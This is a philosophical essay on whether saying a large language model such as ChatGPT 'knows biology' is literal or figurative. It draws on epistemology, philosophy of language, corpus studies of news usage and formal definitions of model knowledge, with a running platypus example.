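# Does ChatGPT know biology? Literal and metaphorical ascriptions of knowledge to large language models

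## What does the sentence "ChatGPT knows biology" say?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and people soon began asking it questions they would once have asked a teacher or a search engine, many of them about biology. It answers many of these correctly and in fluent sentences, so people say every day that ChatGPT "knows biology" without finding it odd.

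Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence can be literally true. In *AI Boom or Doom?*, Paul Thagard (2026) argues that it can, because on the best available understanding of how human knowledge arises, AI models have knowledge too. Murray Shanahan once wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything". Readers took this as a claim about the ultimate nature of such machines, but he later explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he had meant a more modest point about when words such as "belief" are appropriate and when they mislead.

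Some of the disagreement comes from the sentence itself. It has three words, and a speaker can mean more than one thing by each.

### "ChatGPT"

In the strict sense, a large language model (LLM) is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Shanahan points out that such a function does nothing on its own. ChatGPT is an application that OpenAI has built by combining an LLM with standing instructions, an interface, and tools such as web search. People often call the whole application an LLM too, which causes some confusion.

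Suppose a user types "Are platypuses mammals?" Software cuts the question into tokens. "Mammals" may be a single token, while a rarer word like "platypuses" may be split into several. Each token becomes a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The vector for "mammals" starts out the same in any sentence, but by the last layer it reflects that this is a question about platypuses.

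The network then computes, for each token in its vocabulary,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability of that token given everything before it. With invented figures, "Yes" might get 0.9, "Platypuses" 0.06 and "No" 0.01. A loop in the surrounding software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. With "Yes" in place, a comma becomes likely, then "platypuses", then "are", until the reply reads "Yes, platypuses are mammals, although they lay eggs" and the likeliest next item is a marker for the end of the turn. A second, outer loop hands the conversation back to the user. Because the inner loop draws from a distribution, the same question can get differently worded answers on different days. Now and then an unlikely wrong token gets through.

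The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are the numerical strengths of the connections between its units. The network does not look up a stored sentence about platypuses at any point in this process. Thagard gives billions of parameters for GPT-3 (2020) and more than a trillion for GPT-4 (2023). The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, since OpenAI published no parameter count when it released GPT-4.

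Training sets the parameters. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) divides it into two stages. During pretraining, the network goes through text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and predicts each next token. Suppose the text reads "The platypus is an egg-laying" and the next word is "mammal", to which the network gave a probability of only 0.2. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that "mammal" would get a higher probability there next time. An enormous number of these corrections produce a base model, which continues text plausibly but is poor at conversation. Given the platypus question, a base model might well continue with more quiz questions.

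In posttraining, developers train the base model to answer prompts. They use selected examples of prompts with good responses, and then responses that people have ranked, to make helpful and honest answers more likely. Many recent models also produce intermediate steps before a final answer, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a machine which only predicts the next word cannot know anything. This inference overlooks posttraining and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection favoured hearts because animals that had them left more offspring, but someone who describes a heart purely in terms of offspring leaves out that it pumps blood. Finding out whether anything inside a language model deserves to be called knowledge requires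 studying the trained model, because its training objective does not settle the question.

The name "ChatGPT" also covers several models at once, and OpenAI changes them often. In late November 2026, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers are receiving GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary chat, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol remains available there until 23 December. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans, but the company's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

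These differences affect how often the answers are right. On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. So "ChatGPT knows biology" could in principle be true of one person's chatbot and false of her neighbour's, or true in September and false in November. Web search is a further complication, because a correct answer may then depend more on a page the software has just fetched than on the model's parameters.

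### "Knows"

The English verb "know" covers several kinds of knowledge. Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is true, such as that platypuses lay eggs. Know-how, which the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished from it, is being able to do something. A technician who knows how to run a gel can separate fragments of DNA by drawing them through a jelly with an electric current. She may find it hard to describe what she does, and a student who can recite the protocol may still ruin the gel. Bertrand Russell also identified knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from direct experience. A keeper who has handled platypuses for years knows them in a way that someone who has only read about them does not. French and German use separate verbs for knowing facts (*savoir*, *wissen*) and for acquaintance (*connaître*, *kennen*).

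A chatbot might do well on one of these and badly on another. Thagard says that ChatGPT has abundant knowledge of everyday and scientific facts but is deficient in know-how, since it can explain how to milk a cow but can't milk one.

Most of the philosophical argument concerns propositional knowledge, and it usually starts from an analysis that philosophers trace back to Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*. On this analysis a person knows that *p* (where *p* stands for any statement) if and only if

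- *p* is true,
- the person believes that *p*, and
- the person is justified in believing that *p*.

A student who has read in a reliable textbook that platypuses are mammals, and believes it, meets all three conditions. A classmate who is certain that they are birds has a false belief. Another, who believes that they are mammals because of a coin toss, has a true belief but no justification for it. A student who writes "mammal" in the exam but is convinced that the textbook is wrong lacks the belief. Thagard complains that the formula leaves truth, belief and justification unexplained, and all three are disputed.

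In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in a three-page paper that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Thagard gives a simple example. You see a blue car parked on your street and believe that there is a blue car there. While you are looking elsewhere, someone drives it away and another blue car takes its place. Your belief is true and well grounded, but the car that makes it true is not the one you saw. Most philosophers judge that you do not know there is a blue car on your street, because you are right only by luck. If they are correct, the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge, though each may still be necessary. A language model that met all three could still lack knowledge if its correct answers were lucky in the same way.

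One of many attempted repairs is reliabilism, developed by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a true belief is knowledge, or is justified, when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Ordinary eyesight in daylight is such a process and guessing is not, although Goldman never specified how high the share of true beliefs has to be.

Thagard prefers not to define knowledge strictly. He describes the concept through standard examples, typical features, and its use in explaining why people get things right. He also thinks the old analysis is too narrow, because it recognises only beliefs that one could put in a sentence and so leaves out know-how and acquaintance. On his approach, ChatGPT could lack one or two typical features of knowledge and still qualify, whereas failing a single condition of a strict definition would rule it out.

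### "Biology"

The object of "knows" in "ChatGPT knows biology" is a field, not a fact or a skill, so none of these accounts quite fits the sentence. People who say it don't mean that ChatGPT is acquainted with biology, even though "knows biology" grammatically resembles "knows Paris", which suggests acquaintance. Someone who knows biology has a large stock of connected truths and can use them.

Knowing biology differs from knowing a list of biological facts, and a follow-up question can reveal the difference. Someone who has memorized a thousand true sentences from flash cards, including "Platypuses are mammals", cannot explain how an animal that lays eggs can be a mammal unless another card happens to cover it. A biologist can explain that mammals are a lineage whose members feed their young on milk, that platypuses do this too, and that laying eggs is an ancestral trait that their branch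 kept and most other mammals lost. She could probably also say something sensible about a species that was new to her.

Knowing a subject differs from knowing a fact in other ways too. It comes in degrees, since one can know a little biology but can hardly know a little that platypuses are mammals. One can also know a subject while being mistaken about parts of it. A botany professor who has been wrong for years about the life cycle of an obscure fern still knows biology. An occasional false answer from ChatGPT therefore does not refute the sentence "ChatGPT knows biology", and a correct answer about platypuses does little to establish it.

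Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, the underlying capacity the task is supposed to reveal. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models and conclude that success on a test is at best defeasible evidence of competence, which further findings can overturn. The training text may have included the test questions or very similar ones. Or the model may have learned a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answers, in which case a trivial change of wording can make its performance drop sharply.

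The worry about flash cards is serious for a network trained on trillions of words. But while language models memorise some passages word for word, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they are not literally giant card indexes. Millière and Buckner add that a failure does not necessarily show that a system lacks a capacity, since it may have failed for some unrelated reason.

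### Four ways to take the sentence

Two people could agree on which model they were discussing, what knowledge is and what counts as biology, and still mean different things by the sentence. Shanahan imagines telling a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist". A more careful speaker would say that the model's parameters predispose it to emit a certain string of characters when prompted with another string, but nobody talks like that. The loose version is easier, and it helps people make sense of what the chatbot outputs next. We can't tell from its usefulness how the speaker means it. The best clue is usually which further conclusions the speaker is prepared to draw. There are four main things the speaker could mean.

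- On the literal reading, "knows" has the same sense as in "My sister knows biology", and the sentence is true as it stands. ChatGPT would then be a knower, and any theory of knowledge that demands something ChatGPT lacks would be mistaken.
- On the metaphorical reading, the speaker is inviting a comparison with a knower without saying that there is one. The sentence would be false at face value, however apt, and it would be an error to infer from it that ChatGPT believes anything about platypuses.
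- Perhaps "knows" has acquired an extended sense, a new and established meaning, as "memory" did once engineers used it of computers. In that case the sentence could be literally true, but its truth would leave open how much ChatGPT has in common with a biologist.
- The speaker may be engaged in a pretence, much as readers say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street; philosophers call this view fictionalism. Shanahan comes close to it in a footnote, where he mentions an earlier suggestion of his and two colleagues that human terms do less harm if people treat a chatbot's behaviour as role play. If this is right, people can go on saying that ChatGPT knows biology without committing themselves to any view of what is inside the machine.

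## When is "knows" literal, and when is it a figure of speech?

Speakers rarely say which of these readings they mean, and many couldn't say if asked. Philosophers of language have rough tests for telling a figurative statement from a literal one, and it helps to start with easy cases. People say "My phone knows where I am" of any phone with a satellite receiver, and chess players say "The chess program knows this opening". The harder case is "ChatGPT knows that platypuses lay eggs", which might resemble either the remark about the phone or "My sister knows that platypuses lay eggs".

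### Does the speaker accept what follows?

Someone who says that her sister knows that platypuses lay eggs is committed to saying that platypuses do lay eggs and that her sister believes it. She also implies that one can ask the sister about it, and that the sister would be surprised to read of a platypus giving birth to live young. A speaker who uses "knows" as a figure of speech accepts few of these consequences and backs down when pressed.

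In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), who defend the literal reading, test whether a remark is figurative by asking whether the speaker backs down when questioned. A man complains that his refrigerator is angry with him because the ice machine keeps turning off. When a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, he says no, he only means that the machine isn't working properly. Suppose he then says that ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London, and the friend asks whether ChatGPT really tells people things. He says yes, and adds that it gave him detailed instructions with several routes.

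The phone falls somewhere in between. If the dot on the map is in the wrong street, the owner says the phone doesn't know where she is, so her use of "know" does depend on whether the phone is right. She applies few other standards for knowledge, and she would be joking if she said the phone was surprised to be in Leeds. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the similar example "My phone thinks we're in the car park". He considers such phrases harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask a watch to get it right next time.

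The player who says the chess program "knows" an opening expects it to make correct moves for the first dozen turns or so, and would probably defend the word if challenged. But a person who knows an opening can usually explain what the moves are for, and the player doesn't expect that of a traditional program, which stores the moves in a table.

Someone who says ChatGPT knows that platypuses lay eggs also expects it to correct a pupil who writes that all mammals bear live young, and may complain that it "should have known better" if it doesn't. Speakers differ over whether ChatGPT believes anything or could be surprised.

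The retraction test has limits even as a guide to what speakers mean. Cappelen and Dever wrote their dialogues themselves, and the ones about chatbots use the verbs "tell", "find" and "converse", never "know". A speaker who refuses to back down may also be wrong, like the people who insisted that the sun goes round the earth. Her refusal also doesn't show whether she is using a word in its ordinary sense or an extended one. An engineer, for example, will insist that a laptop really has memory without supposing that it can remember things as a person does.

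### Can one say the same thing without "knows"?

People who use a figure of speech can often paraphrase it literally, as the refrigerator's owner could. "My phone knows where I am" can be replaced with "My phone has calculated its position, and I have it with me" without losing anything the owner meant. "The program knows the opening" can be replaced with "The program has replies to these moves in a table" with little loss.

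Following Shanahan's pattern, one could paraphrase "ChatGPT knows that platypuses lay eggs" as "ChatGPT's parameters make 'Yes' a very likely output after 'Do platypuses lay eggs?'" This is too narrow, because the speaker also expects the right answer in French, in a crossword, and in a story about a zookeeper preparing for young platypuses. The easiest way to extend the list is to ask what somebody who knew that platypuses lay eggs would say. Cappelen and Dever notice something similar about "Claude answered my question" (Claude is Anthropic's chatbot). Loose talk normally stands in for a more precise statement, but in this case nobody ever utters the precise version.

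They also try adding words such as "roughly". "Dinner will be ready in an hour" is loose, and a careful cook can say "in roughly an hour". But "Claude roughly answered my question" means that Claude did answer, though only partly to the point. "My phone roughly knows where I am" is good English, but "roughly" there applies to the location, as when the phone shows the right street but the wrong house. So "knows" does not seem to be an approximation in any of these sentences. It could still be a metaphor, since metaphors such as "Juliet is the sun" resist "roughly" too.

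The lack of a paraphrase is weak evidence that a sentence is literally true, since Romeo's metaphor about Juliet has no complete paraphrase either. It may only show that nobody yet understands the machine well enough to describe it in other terms. Having a paraphrase also doesn't make the original sentence false. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, as Cappelen and Dever point out, and it is still worth a hundred dollars. Even if neuroscientists could describe everything that happens in the sister's brain, she would still know about platypuses.

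### Can one "know" cover both subjects?

"She arrived in a taxi and a bad temper" is a joke because "in" has two meanings at once. "The river and the boy both have big mouths" is jarring in the same way, but "The biologist and ChatGPT both know that platypuses lay eggs" is hardly jarring.

Cappelen and Dever argue from sentences that apply one verb to both a person and a model, such as "Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question." Similarly, if one person says "Simon answered our question" and another adds "So did Claude", "so did" must keep the meaning that "answered" had for Simon. If the verb were used loosely for Claude, it would have to be used loosely for Simon too, and nobody has a reason to speak loosely about Simon.

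This is good evidence that "know" is not ambiguous in the way "mouth" is. But "My wife and my phone both know where I am" and "The grandmaster and the program both know this opening" also pass the test. If passing proved that ChatGPT knows things in the full human sense, it would prove the same of the phone. More likely, "know" has a broad sense, something like having information and being able to use it. The biologist meets that condition and many others, so a speaker who applies the broad sense to her isn't speaking loosely. Some writers define such a sense explicitly, as Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul do with "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks.

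Shanahan discusses a sentence that applies "knew" to both a person and a program. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, an imaginary program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might then remark that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan finds the remark reasonable but asks whether "knew" means the same thing for both. The grammar can't settle this, because the answer depends on what we mean when we say Bob knew, and how much of that is also true of BOT.

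### How little could the word demand?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought a machine might need very little to count as believing or knowing something. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He treats usefulness as a separate matter, and calls an ascription useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

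McCarthy's simplest case is a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe beliefs to it about other things, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. Nor does he think it understands the concept "too cold", since those words are in our language, not the thermostat's. McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he offers the example partly to provoke. He is more serious about using such ascriptions when something needs repair. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered which of two thermostats had a false belief about the temperature. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve. He would even say that a thermostat with cut wires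 still knows whether the room is too cold, because that description helps whoever has to fix it.

Behind the examples lies a definition. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. McCarthy thought it impossible to write down one such rule that would fit every machine. He therefore defined what makes a rule a good one, with a second predicate

β(W, M, B),

which holds when B is a good way of ascribing beliefs to machine M in world W. A good B gives the machine the obvious consequences of what it already believes. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, should change for sensible reasons such as new observations, and should make the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable pursuit of its goals. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them unless it is lying. B should also be economical, so that if a shorter list of beliefs explains everything a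 longer one does, the shorter list wins. A stone, which does nothing, therefore believes nothing.

On these criteria, a chatbot that says platypuses lay eggs should also say that some mammals lay eggs, and should keep saying so when the question is reworded. This is stricter than the thermostat example suggests. McCarthy meant to allow that many machines have beliefs, while being cautious about which beliefs they have.

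The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held a related view. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of interpreting a thing's behaviour by, in words that Shanahan quotes, "treating it as if it were a rational agent". A person playing against a chess program does best to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and to expect the move that such a player would choose. She could in principle work out the same move from the machine's wiring, but far too slowly. The stance works on ChatGPT too. Someone who assumes that it knows platypuses lay eggs and is trying to help can predict how it will answer a user who asks how to tell when a platypus is about to give birth.

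Dennett held that if treating a thing as if it had beliefs predicts its behaviour reliably and in great variety, then it is a believer in the full sense, and there is nothing further to find out. His "as if" does not mean, as many readers assume, that the beliefs are not real. He also saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, except that the strategy yields more and richer predictions about the person. Shanahan uses the stance more modestly, to excuse everyday turns of phrase. McCarthy agreed with Dennett on the main point but thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much. He observed that the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, so by this measure they knew the moves of an opening but very little else about it. They could not, for example, represent the thought that a certain pawn was weak and that White might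 cramp Black by attacking it.

The philosopher John Searle made fun of the thermostat example in *Minds, Brains, and Science*. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the same three in reply. "I admire McCarthy's courage," Searle wrote. He makes his serious objection in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he compares "I am thirsty" with "My lawn is thirsty". The first ascribes a real mental state, while the second is just a way of saying that the lawn needs water. Searle says the second ascribes only "as-if" intentionality (intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about platypuses). He warns that anyone who counts the as-if kind as real will find minds everywhere, since even water flowing downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

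Dennett can answer the examples of the lawn and the water by pointing out that attributing beliefs to them doesn't help anyone predict more about them, and that physics predicts their behaviour just as quickly. The real disagreement is over whether successful prediction could ever turn as-if knowledge into knowledge, and Dennett has no such answer for someone who thinks it couldn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) sides with Searle, at least on method. It accepts that current systems do things that support "as-if" descriptions, but holds that any stronger claim needs separate evidence for each capacity.

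Carrie Figdor defends literal uses without relying on prediction alone. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she argues that biologists are often speaking literally when they write that plants choose, bacteria communicate and neurons anticipate. The usual view is that these words are metaphors, or technical terms that happen to look like ordinary words. Psychologists model human decisions with equations in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and researchers have found that the same equations fit the choices of fruit flies. Figdor says that if scientists discover that one quantitative structure underlies both cases, they have learned something about what deciding is, and the word applies to flies in the same sense as it applies to us.

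On this view, whether "knows" is literally true of a machine would be an open scientific question, which seems better than judging by how the sentence sounds. But the view gives only limited help with ChatGPT, because psychologists don't yet have an agreed equation for knowing that platypuses lay eggs that they could try to fit to both the biologist and ChatGPT.

### Shanahan on Bob and BOT

Shanahan argues against the stronger readings by comparing Bob's answer with BOT's. Bob understands that a person is asking, has some idea of what Alice already knows, and means to inform her. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask somebody who has been there or argue the point. BOT produces a likely continuation of a text that includes her question. Shanahan allows that the model inside BOT might "know" which words tend to follow which. But knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country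 to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with the rhyme "Twinkle, twinkle, little star". A model can predict that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but those words don't state a fact that anyone could know.

The example shows that predicting words and knowing facts are different, but not that a system trained to predict words can't come to know facts. Drawing that conclusion would repeat the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever call a similar step the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Shanahan anticipated this objection and replied that whatever mechanisms training produces, a bare model has nothing outside its text against which to check its words. He is willing to say that the model encodes or contains knowledge, as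 an encyclopedia does. But saying "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech.

Shanahan clarified in 2024 that these are claims about when a word is appropriate, and that a word may suit a person but not a model that says the same thing. He had already written in the original paper, in a footnote about "really", that the question is whether we still want to use the word once we have learned more about how a thing works. He describes a series of systems in which the need for caution gradually lessens: the bare model, a simple chatbot, a system that also takes in images, one that can fetch web pages or run code, and one that controls a robot. ChatGPT in 2026 is well beyond BOT in this series.

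However, a true remark can be inappropriate because it is misleading, and a doctor might avoid saying "The scanner knows you have a fracture" for that reason alone. So a literalist can accept nearly all of Shanahan's advice about caution and still hold that ChatGPT knows that platypuses lay eggs.

### Taking the answer at face value

Cappelen and Dever think that most people in this debate wrongly start from a theory of language instead of from observation. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. We don't need a theory of language first, and linguists still disagree about what one would look like. Cappelen and Dever propose to treat chatbots the same way. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, we observe that it understands the question and answers it. They then reason that whatever reliably gives correct answers to a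 range of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that whatever knows things also has beliefs. Applied to biology, their argument concludes that "ChatGPT knows things about biology" is literally true, in the ordinary sense of "knows".

They offer this as an argument from evidence, not as a definition of knowing. When we find Jones standing over a body with a knife, we conclude that he killed the person, even though an innocent man could in principle be standing there. Similarly, the possibility of imagining machines that talk without understanding does not cancel the evidence from real conversations.

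One way to resist the argument early is to agree, as the character Adam does in the book, that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but deny that it knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers set exams because correct answers are a sign of knowledge, and that without knowledge Claude's success would look like an unexplained fluke. The first reply has some force, since Adam needs a reason for treating Claude differently from a student. The second doesn't account for the phone, which repeatedly reports its position correctly. Everyone understands why it succeeds, and hardly anybody thinks the explanation requires it to know its whereabouts as a person does.

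The observation itself also needs defending. Cappelen and Dever hold that people are superb at detecting minds, and would put our reliability at "well over 99%". We rarely take a refrigerator to have a mind or a neighbour to lack one. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with scripted replies, impressed some of its users, but Cappelen and Dever say the impression never lasted. A company vice-president who did not realise he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four of its replies.

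That record comes from a world in which everything that could keep up a long conversation was a person. Someone who judged only by fluent conversation would have been right just as often, yet her verdict on ChatGPT would be weak evidence. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry, that we first identify something as a person and then infer that it has a mind. They point out that we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that bodies matter little to us, but it doesn't show that conversation matters less. Freire and colleagues make the point about ELIZA directly. They describe a "linguistic pareidolia", in which people perceive a mind behind text that resembles human talk, much as they see faces in clouds. If that is what happens, a better chatbot would produce a more durable illusion, and the impression's durability would be no evidence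 that it is correct.

### Are users only pretending?

The philosopher Fintan Mallory explains the same conversations differently. His "Fictionalism about Chatbots" (2023) uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects serve as props. Children at a pretend tea party use leaves as cups. If the wind carries off a leaf, then in the game someone has lost a cup, although nobody decided this. For Mallory, the prop in a conversation with a chatbot is the text on the screen. When the program outputs "Platypuses lay eggs", it becomes true in the game that the chatbot has said so. This is how the character can surprise a user who is partly making it up.

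Cappelen and Dever raise several difficulties for the view that we only pretend ChatGPT is a speaker. People normally know when they are pretending, but users who are asked whether ChatGPT really answered say yes. Pretending takes effort, so children's pretend tea parties end, whereas nobody seems to need a rest from treating ChatGPT as a speaker. People who are pretending can also change the rules, so that a broom that was a horse becomes a dragon, but users don't decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count today as a question about films.

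The last of these is weaker than it seems. Readers of a detective novel can't change the rules either, since the words on the page fix what the detective does, but they are still engaged in make-believe. The point about what people say of themselves is harder to answer, and it makes fictionalism implausible as a description of ordinary users. Fictionalism could still be a recommendation. Someone could grant that most users sincerely think ChatGPT knows things, and advise them to treat saying so as a game from now on. But that person would have to explain why a student may rely on the game when writing in an exam that platypuses lay eggs. The explanation would presumably be that the text is reliable, in which case the reliability justifies relying on it and the pretence adds rather little.

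Shanahan and his colleagues make a separate suggestion, that the chatbot itself is playing a role. Cappelen and Dever object that an actor playing someone who answers questions needs more beliefs and intentions than a person who simply answers them.

### How news writers use the verb

Much of this depends on how people talk. Cappelen and Dever say that users everywhere describe chatbots in mental terms. They cite a 2024 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which covered more than 600,000 research papers and 13,000 news articles and found that such language was common and increasing.

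Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith got a different result in 2025. They searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with what they call mental verbs, such as "needs", "learns", "means", "understands" and "knows". They then examined the pairings in context. Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that the pairings were much less frequent than the team had expected, and that Aune called the result "the exact opposite" of her prediction.

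The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Aune and her colleagues looked for verbs of thinking, while most of Cappelen and Dever's examples use verbs of speaking, such as "answer", "explain" and "tell". A newspaper may write every day that ChatGPT said something but hardly ever that it knew something. Journalists also work with editors and style guides. Aune has had students who call ChatGPT "he", and her team would like to study social media, where nobody enforces a style guide.

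The team's reading of the examples matters more to the question of literal meaning than the count does. They did not treat a mental verb as humanising merely because its subject was a machine. Mackiewicz told Draisey that "ChatGPT knows" looks humanising but isn't necessarily, and that such uses lie on a spectrum. "AI needs more electricity", for instance, implies no more about a mind than "The car needs petrol", and "learns" has a technical meaning for engineers that other readers may miss. She therefore thinks strict lists of forbidden words are a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* is stricter and counts verbs such as "think" and "understand" as misleading when people apply them to these systems.

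Aune prefers to say that ChatGPT takes up a prompt and outputs text. The sentence "ChatGPT output text stating that platypuses lay eggs" is uncontroversial, but it would be true even if this had happened only once, by accident. A person who says that ChatGPT knows that platypuses lay eggs usually means that it would say so again if asked.

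## Does a language model meet the standard definitions of knowledge?

Computer scientists were testing language models for knowledge before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues gave models sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. Many later studies copied the method. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the result can depend on the wording. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is __" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg", and it is then unclear whether it knows the capital.

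The five University of Copenhagen researchers turned to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, for better standards. They picked five definitions of knowledge and turned each into a condition for a model M to know a statement p.

| Definition | Philosopher they cite | M knows p if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | p is true, and M believes p and everything that follows from it, without contradiction |
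| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | p is true, M believes p, and M is "partially interpretable", so that someone can recover a rationale for p |
| Unanalysable knowledge | Timothy Williamson | M's "knowledge bank" includes p |
| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates whatever causes the belief |
| Predictive success | J. L. Austin | M probably knows p in the true-belief sense, and probably knows its relevant consequences too |

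Four of the five definitions require an account of what it means for a model to believe something. Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes p when it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because a model gives a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence, so a tester has to compare "Platypuses are mammals" with alternatives such as "Platypuses are birds".

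Confidence of this kind is not very stable. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which also starts from justified true belief, measured how models' confidence changed when they received different kinds of evidence. Confidence and accuracy were high with correct and relevant evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both, although by the rules of probability it should make no difference. A model might therefore count as believing that platypuses are mammals when a user simply asks, but not when the question follows a paragraph about train timetables. This assumes that confidence amounts to belief, which is a further question.

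### The platypus test

Fierro and colleagues applied their definitions to the statement "Platypuses are mammals", using Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta. It has about eight billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020, so its mistakes are poor evidence about ChatGPT's answers in 2026. The example is more useful as a test of the definitions.

The model said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. If the second claim covers every mammal, the two claims imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore failed the true-belief definition, but it met the definitions based on justified true belief and predictive success. The other two definitions depend on what happens inside the network, and a handful of questions isn't enough to determine that.

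It may seem strange that a model could fail on true belief and pass on *justified* true belief, since the second sounds more demanding. The reason is that the two definitions use different notions of belief. For justified true belief, high confidence is enough. For true belief alone, Fierro and colleagues require something stronger that they write as "believed+". M believes+ p if and only if

- M believes p,
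- M believes every statement q that p implies, and
- M believes no statement q that implies that p is false.

People who define knowledge as true belief need a stronger notion of belief to exclude lucky guesses. Sartwell argues that a guess is not a belief, because a belief always belongs to a system of related beliefs.

Llama may not have broken these rules as literally stated, because they apply to one statement at a time, and its two remarks imply that platypuses are not mammals only when combined. A model can be confident of each of two statements without being confident that both are true. Suppose that belief requires a confidence of 0.85, and that the model's confidence in each remark is 0.9. If the two are independent, its confidence that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low to count as belief. A rule about sets of statements would close this technical gap.

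A bigger problem for the verdict is that "mammals do not lay eggs" can be read as allowing exceptions. People say that birds fly, and they don't take it back when someone mentions penguins. Linguists call such sentences generics: they describe what is normal for a kind and allow exceptions. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is true of all living mammals except the platypus and the echidnas, and a zoology lecturer might well say it just before introducing the platypus. If the model's statement was a generic, there was no contradiction. One of the model's answers contains the phrase "like most other mammals", which suggests that the statement allowed for exceptions.

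A small model may also have picked up two common sentences without connecting them. A tester could check by asking "Does any mammal lay eggs?" A student who understood the generalisation as a generic would answer "Yes, the platypus". If the model answered "No" and then repeated that platypuses are egg-laying mammals, it would actually be contradicting itself.

### Would a biologist pass?

The second rule, that M must believe everything p implies, is too strict for anyone to meet. "Platypuses are mammals" implies infinitely many other statements, including "Anything that is not a mammal is not a platypus" and "Either platypuses are mammals or Napoleon was Dutch". Nobody has considered more than a few of them. The rule would also require a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved yet.

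The third rule is even stricter. Suppose a biologist once worked out 17 × 23 in her head and still believes her answer, 381. The right answer is 391, and a false statement of arithmetic could not have been true. In standard logic, a statement that could not have been true implies every statement, including "Platypuses are not mammals". One of her beliefs therefore implies that platypuses are not mammals, so she does not believe+ that they are. By this definition, she doesn't know that platypuses are mammals or, by the same reasoning, anything else.

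In the passage that Fierro and colleagues quote, Sartwell says that nobody could believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) without having any related beliefs. He seems to require only some related beliefs, whereas the formal version requires all of them.

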